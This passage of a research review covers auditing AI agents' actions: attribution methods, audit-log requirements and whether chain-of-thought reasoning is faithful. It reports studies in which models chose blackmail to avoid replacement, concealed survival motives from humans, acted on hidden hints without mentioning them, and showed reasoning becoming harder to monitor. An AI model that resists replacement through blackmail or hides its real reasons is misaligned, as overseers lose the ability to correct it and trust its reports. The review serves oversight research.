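- A search agent wrongly answered "Belarus". The main influence was an early search result with "Belarusian" in its title.

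In the Belarus run, sentences where the agent said it still hadn't found the answer also scored highly. They aren't evidence for Belarus, so a high score shows that a sentence made the action more likely, but not that it supported the action.

Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% when the researchers scored sentences only by removing each one. Those figures fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may come from just two cases. Keeping only unanimous choices also removes the hard cases. The five people judged from the text what had probably influenced the model, so their agreement with the method is better evidence that its explanations are plausible than that they are true.

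### Different questions about the same action

Giving each component of an agent's history a single score assumes that an action has one explanation. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right trace depends on what the auditor wants to know. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, an auditor may ask which policy governed the cancellation or where the booking number came from. The policy is in the agent's instructions, and the number is in the customer's message. A single ranking has to put one above the other, although each correctly answers a different question.

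The A3Bench benchmark contains 1,396 questions about actions in simulated customer-service and office tasks. Each question is about one of four things: the policy an action rests on, the origin of one of its parameters, how an earlier failure led to it, or what led to an unsafe action. The labels for each question give the *source*, which is the place in the history where the relevant basis first took effect, and the steps that carried it to the action. The typical history has about 23 steps, with the source five steps before the action.

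Many commercial models don't let outsiders inspect their internal workings, so the method uses small open models as proxies. It works as follows:

1. Turn the question into an alternative action. For a question about a booking number, the alternative is to do something that doesn't commit to that number.
2. Show a proxy the history and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative.
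3. Calculate how sensitive its preference is to each word of the history.
4. Give more weight to words that resemble the question, and add up the scores for each part of the history.

Three proxies do this independently. If they agree on the source, the system accepts it. If not, a slightly larger model chooses among their top candidates.

The system named the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models asked directly. It also took about half as long. The results varied widely between kinds of question.

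| Question | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy the action rests on | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How an earlier failure led to it | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a parameter came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What lay behind an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the proxy system gets a parameter's source wrong, it usually picks a later mention instead of the origin. In one run, an agent finds a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12, uses it to change another order at step 17, and then updates the customer's account. The system gives step 17 as the postcode's source instead of step 12. On questions about policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often chose a general statement of what the agent could do instead of the clause that applied, such as one requiring the customer's confirmation. These results suggest that an auditor would do better to choose a method for each kind of question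 than to use one for everything.

Reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions because another source was also plausible. Without those questions, the proxy system is still more accurate overall, by 70.4% to 67.9%. But if each kind of question counts equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is slightly ahead, by 66.4% to 65.0%. The evidence that the proxy system is more accurate is therefore weaker than the evidence that it saves time.

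Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that the question changes the answer. They kept the run and the action the same but replaced the question with one whose answer was a different source. A source scored 1 for ranking first and 0.5 for ranking second. The original source's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.36, while the source that fitted the new question scored 0.70.

In a separate test, some proxies that were poor at predicting the agent's action ranked the action's sources better than the agent's own model did. This is convenient for auditors, but it means the ranking measures which parts of the history are relevant to the action, not what caused this particular agent to act. A proxy would trace a refund to the same policy whether the agent follows the rules or reacts to "duplicate". Liu and colleagues accept this limit, describing their traces as an account of the visible history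 and making no causal claim about the model that acted.

### What removal, holding fixed and ranking establish

The methods differ in what they change, and so in what a positive result establishes.

| Test | What a strong result shows | What a weak result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one part | The part was necessary in this history | Another part may have been enough by itself |
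| Hold a part fixed and vary the rest | The part was sufficient for the variations tried | The part may still be necessary along with others |
| Rank all the parts | The part is more closely connected to the action than the others are | The part may still be necessary or sufficient |

If removing one part of the history stops the action, that part is a contrastive explanation with one element. If the agent still acts, the auditor learns much less, because a second ground may be sufficient without the first, as with the two rocks and the bottle. To rule this out, the auditor would have to remove several parts together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the history.

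The kind of change also matters. An agent may respond to deleting the statement that a charge is a duplicate but not to replacing it with a statement that the charge isn't a duplicate, or vice versa.

Shah holds some steps fixed and redraws the others, which estimates the probability that the outcome stays the same given the fixed steps. This probability is the δ in the definition of a probabilistic sufficient reason. In the artificial example, holding both mistakes fixed guarantees the failure, while holding either one alone preserves it only 30% of the time. The agent's own policy generates the redrawn steps, so many of the variations are realistic, but the guarantee is narrower because every rerun starts from the same customer's message. Steps that guarantee a refund for this customer may not guarantee one for the next.

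Qian and colleagues' Hold score tests only one variation, which removes everything except the sentence. The model then receives a sentence without its instructions or tools, an input it would never encounter in use. A high score is weak evidence of sufficiency because, as in the ERASER benchmark, the action might change if the removed text were replaced with different text.

A ranking doesn't establish that any part of the history was necessary or sufficient for the action, because some part always ranks first, even when no part matters alone. It does help an auditor decide what to test. The proxies can rank a whole history with only a few calculations, and the auditor can then reserve reruns, which take more computation, for the top-ranked parts.

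### What the record has to contain

No method can trace an action to something that nobody recorded. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, consider an agent that reads customer records and sends an email, which turns out to disclose private information. They list five things an auditor needs from the record:

- *Action recoverability:* it shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log entry for a database query is of little use without the query and its result.
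- *Lifecycle coverage:* it includes blocked attempts, retries and approvals. The email may look different if a filter had stopped an earlier version.
- *Policy checkability:* it contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent broke a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution:* it shows who delegated what to whom, back to the original request.
- *Evidence integrity:* it would reveal whether anyone had altered it.

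Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a manager's approval and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent complied, however long the log is. An approval that was never logged also can't appear in any trace, so the tracing method will attribute the action to something else.

Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry linked to the previous one, so later changes can be detected. This typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to respond. The system recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

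If the logs are missing, auditors can sometimes use the text itself to help establish which agent wrote a passage. One method hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. It does not show whether the agent followed the rules.

Even a complete log can be too long to check by reading from top to bottom. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns such a log into a graph that a reviewer can follow backwards from a claim. Its links record, for example, that a step *uses* a file, *produces* a table or *supports* a conclusion, or that a test has *checked* a change. In one of two case studies, a coding agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. The agent then found that it hadn't handled missing nodes, fixed that and ran another test. The final report mentioned a single passing test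 run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

A model infers these links from the raw records, so the links can be wrong. Kim and colleagues keep the original records one click away and describe the graph as an aid to review. They didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors with it.

A link labelled "supports" also means something different from a link showing that something influenced an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, builds its framework on this difference. A false memory can cause an action without supporting anything, and a tool's result can sway a decision without justifying it. The survey therefore separates the full graph of a run, which includes causes and procedures, from a second view that keeps only relations such as support, contradiction and the derivation of one piece of content from another.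 Very different runs can share the same second view, so it can't show how an agent reached its decision.

Attribution by rerunning or removal belongs to the first view, and the lists of required evidence belong to the second. Wang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final output, and that few systems protect their records against tampering.

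## Whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

Auditors would have less need to trace actions from outside the model if they could trust the reasons an agent gives. Agents often write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and many also explain the action to the user afterwards. The stated reasons are *faithful* if they led to the action. The badly built refund agent could write "this is an eligible duplicate charge" whenever it reacts to the word "duplicate". Its explanation would be unfaithful even when the charge was an eligible duplicate.

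Researchers test for faithfulness in two main ways. They test whether the reasoning was necessary by deleting, shortening or rewriting it and checking whether the action changes. They test whether it was sufficient by showing it to a reader, usually another model, and having that reader predict what the agent does, including in altered situations. The rationale measures for classifiers instead feed part of the input back to the same model.

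### Hidden influences on answers

The early evidence came from question answering. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) planted misleading cues in questions and found that models acted on the cues without mentioning them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the models' reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that had used hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

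An agent's written reasoning can help to cause its answer even when it omits the main reason for that answer. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The reasoning therefore passed on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

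### Tasks that require written reasoning

These findings may not carry over to actions. A model can answer many questions without writing anything first, but an agent may have to work out a plan in writing to complete its task at all. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built such a task in *Computation, Not Memory*, where an agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent sometimes learns from a message that a file's lock has been toggled, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history.

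Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it wrote no reasoning, compared with 1.4–2.3% when it did. The researchers then held 400 histories fixed and varied the text just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts that broke the rule | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
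| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Most of these percentages come from only a few dozen attempts, but the differences are large. The benefit came from the content of the reasoning, since meaningless text of the same length didn't help. Even a correct statement of the facts helped less than reasoning that connected the facts to a command.

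Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of the 114, even though the history showed that the file was locked. The written reasoning therefore helped determine the action in this test.

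It is harder to tell which part of the reasoning affected the move. When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The fact that justifies the move, that the file is unlocked, may still have been the operative reason. The rest of the reasoning still contained the plan to move the file, and the model may have formed that plan because the file was unlocked. Editing a premise after the model has drawn its conclusion is therefore a weak test of whether the premise mattered.

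Deleting a plan has a similar problem if the agent has already carried it out. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test in which deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning cut its score from 0.87 to 0.67, while keeping only the latest reasoning preserved the full score. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning did not change the score. The agent may well have needed the plan earlier, but by then it could read the plan's results from the file.

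Decisions depend on written reasoning to different degrees. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained to compare actions chose the better of two household actions 86.5% of the time with a written rationale and 80.75% without one. Writing a rationale may have improved some choices and worsened others, but the model didn't need it for most of its accuracy. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. An agent may therefore need to reason in writing to carry out a task, yet decide on other grounds whether to act.

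Models may also need written reasoning less as they improve. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties the UK AI Security Institute has tracked that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model that needs to write its reasoning down are a poor guide to a much stronger model.

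### Decisions that settle before the reasoning ends

Even when reasoning affects an action, some of it may come after the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that moves through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. The preferred direction changed six times on average, then typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled already, usually hundreds of tokens earlier.

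Roughly the second half of the reasoning wasn't needed to produce the model's move, although it could still have changed it. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

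An agent that always acts on its reasoning passes the necessity test easily, but this dependence also means it will follow bad reasoning. In the household tasks, the original model chose the action favoured by a false rationale 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after training. The trained model is safer, but its reasoning would score as less influential on a necessity test based on planted rationales.

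### Reasons that sound important but aren't

Macar and colleagues tested whether individual stated reasons affected an agent's decision in a scenario where it can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The agent's chain of thought may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive. The researchers removed each sentence and let the model continue from there. Because models often repeat a deleted idea later, the researchers kept intervening until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, and then compared the final decisions.

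In all four models tested, statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The self-preservation statements therefore look more like commentary on the decision than its cause. But this doesn't show that self-preservation played no part, because a model's plan to stop its own replacement can depend on that goal without stating it.

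Other evidence links stated concern for survival more closely to behaviour. *SurvAIval* (2026) compared the private reasoning of three tool-using agents with a separate judge's ratings of their actions. The judge found self-preservation in 59–73% of episodes, depending on the model, when the agent considered its own survival in its reasoning and didn't reject it as a reason, and in 14–20% when the agent rejected it. These are correlations, so they don't contradict the removal results.

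The study also shows that the reasons an agent gives the human can differ from those in its private reasoning. One model's private reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 episodes of self-preservation, but it told the human this in only 17 of those 35. An auditor who has only the explanation given to the human can't assume that it matches the agent's reasoning before it acted.

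The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on how researchers edit it. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences discouraging blackmail that they had written themselves or copied from other chains of thought, the decision changed little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated in that context had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. This seems to conflict with the grid results, where one artificial sentence often changed the move. The results probably differ because Okcu and colleagues forced a choice right after the sentence, while the models in the blackmail scenario could keep reasoning and ignore it. If inserting a sentence doesn't change the decision, that is therefore weak evidence that the reason didn't matter.

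### Predicting the action from the reasons

A simple way to test whether an agent's stated reasons are sufficient for its action is to apply its stated rule to its stated facts and see whether the action follows. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) applies this test to agents playing poker. Each agent had to write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even on a call, the rule it would apply and its decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the gap was more than 5 percentage points, but it called, explaining that its hand was marginal.

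The agents' actions rarely contradicted the decisions they had just stated. This happened in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the decisions didn't always follow from the stated reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and 99.5% of those errors were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically halved the error rate. Evidently, a preference for caution that wasn't part of the rule was affecting its play.

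Measurement errors can make an agent's actions seem to contradict its reasoning when the two almost always match. When Wang's program inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise", instead of reading the line that stated it, the measured mismatch between decision and action rose to 22–26%. This happened because the reasoning often mentioned several options and the program selected the wrong one.

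Altered situations are a more demanding test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

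gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. The models' actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Their own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

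A gain of 0.37 still leaves most of the prediction errors, and about 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle wasn't enough to produce the first choice, even though it supported it.

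Training can improve these scores. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let another model predict the answer in an altered case. This improved the detection of planted cues by 35 points, but prediction in more general cases by only 2. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The reward made reasoning easier to monitor in three models where earlier training had made it harder.

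The tests by Mayne and colleagues and by Hase and Potts used questions with two possible answers, so their scores are not predictions of what agents will do. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a fair test would also have to give the reader the altered tool results. Otherwise, the reader's ignorance of the environment would count against the explanation.

### Checking the reasons before acting

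An agent can check its reasons before it commits to anything, rather than testing them afterwards. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) presents one such method, called SAVER. In the paper's opening example, an agent correctly names a book series, but only by assuming what it was supposed to establish. This resembles the refund on C2 that was correct by luck, except that here the fault lies in the reasoning.

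The method works as follows:

1. The model writes four lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as to start from assumptions or from evidence.
2. A sampling procedure picks two that are usable and differ in structure.
3. An auditor checks each step against the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence. It looks for six faults: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations.
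4. The model repairs only the faulty steps, and each repair has to meet a stated condition.
5. The audit and repair repeat, up to ten times, until no faults remain. The agent then acts on the better of the two.

In one case, the agent had to give an arena's seating capacity. It estimated 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000 in one line of reasoning. The auditor flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a retrieved sentence.

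The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several sources.

| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning with no faults | Faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 38.3% | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0% | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% | 9.1% |

Repair greatly reduced the number of faults without making the answers more accurate. Reducing faults can still be worthwhile, since an agent might store an unsupported claim and rely on it later. But Yuan and colleagues measured the faults with the same auditing protocol that SAVER uses to find and fix them. SAVER keeps revising until it passes that audit, while the other methods don't use its results, so part of SAVER's lead comes from how the faults were measured.

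Yuan and colleagues also use "faithful" to mean that the evidence supports each step, which is different from the step having caused the action. A model could settle on an answer first, then repair its reasoning until every step had support. They say that reasoning determines what an agent does next, but they don't test this for SAVER. All six datasets consist of questions or claims to verify, and the models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well SAVER would work when an agent is about to issue a refund or take another consequential action. They add that SAVER takes more computation than a single pass and that the auditor may share the model's biases.

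### Whether a justification must be the operative reason

People disagree about whether an agent's stated reasons can justify its action if they are sound but didn't lead to it. On one view they can't, so Knoks and Slavkovik's donor, who gave because most doctors have brown eyes, gets no credit for the good reasons that were available. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) argues more narrowly that a rationalisation may help convince people but shouldn't be used to explain the model. It cites research in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were didn't correlate with how well they helped people predict the model.

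The opposing view treats a justification as an argument that anyone can check, regardless of what produced it. If an agent says that charge C2 is an eligible duplicate, a reviewer can look up C2 and apply the company's rule. Lin and colleagues' evaluator takes a similar approach and ignores the model's reasoning. Hase and Potts likewise keep faithfulness separate from merit. A model they train may keep deferring to a supposed Stanford professor, as long as its reasoning discloses the deference.

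The second view seems right for approving a single action. The reviewer needs true facts that are sufficient under the rule, and the agent's explanation saves time by pointing to them. The reviewer can ignore whether the agent acted on those facts, but only if the reviewer checks them. A reviewer who takes the agent's word needs to know whether the agent would have written the same explanation for an ineligible charge.

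To predict what an agent will do next, we need to know the reasons it acted on. A manager who reads one good explanation and then lets the agent pay refunds without review is relying on it to refuse when the facts are different. A sound argument for one refund doesn't show that it will, so the relevant evidence is how the agent behaves in tests where the facts are altered. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures may be defensible, but anyone who used it to predict the next case would have been wrong. A developer who wants to fix a fault also needs to know these reasons. Removing talk of survival from the blackmailing agents' reasoning, for example, would have changed very little.

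Sometimes an action is justified only if the agent acted on a permitted reason. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The names affected which considerations appeared in the model's responses, although such influences are almost never mentioned in what models write. "Overqualified" might be a fair reason to reject someone, and a reviewer could check it against the résumé. But if the employer forbids ethnicity from influencing the decision, the reviewer also has to change the name and see whether the answer changes.
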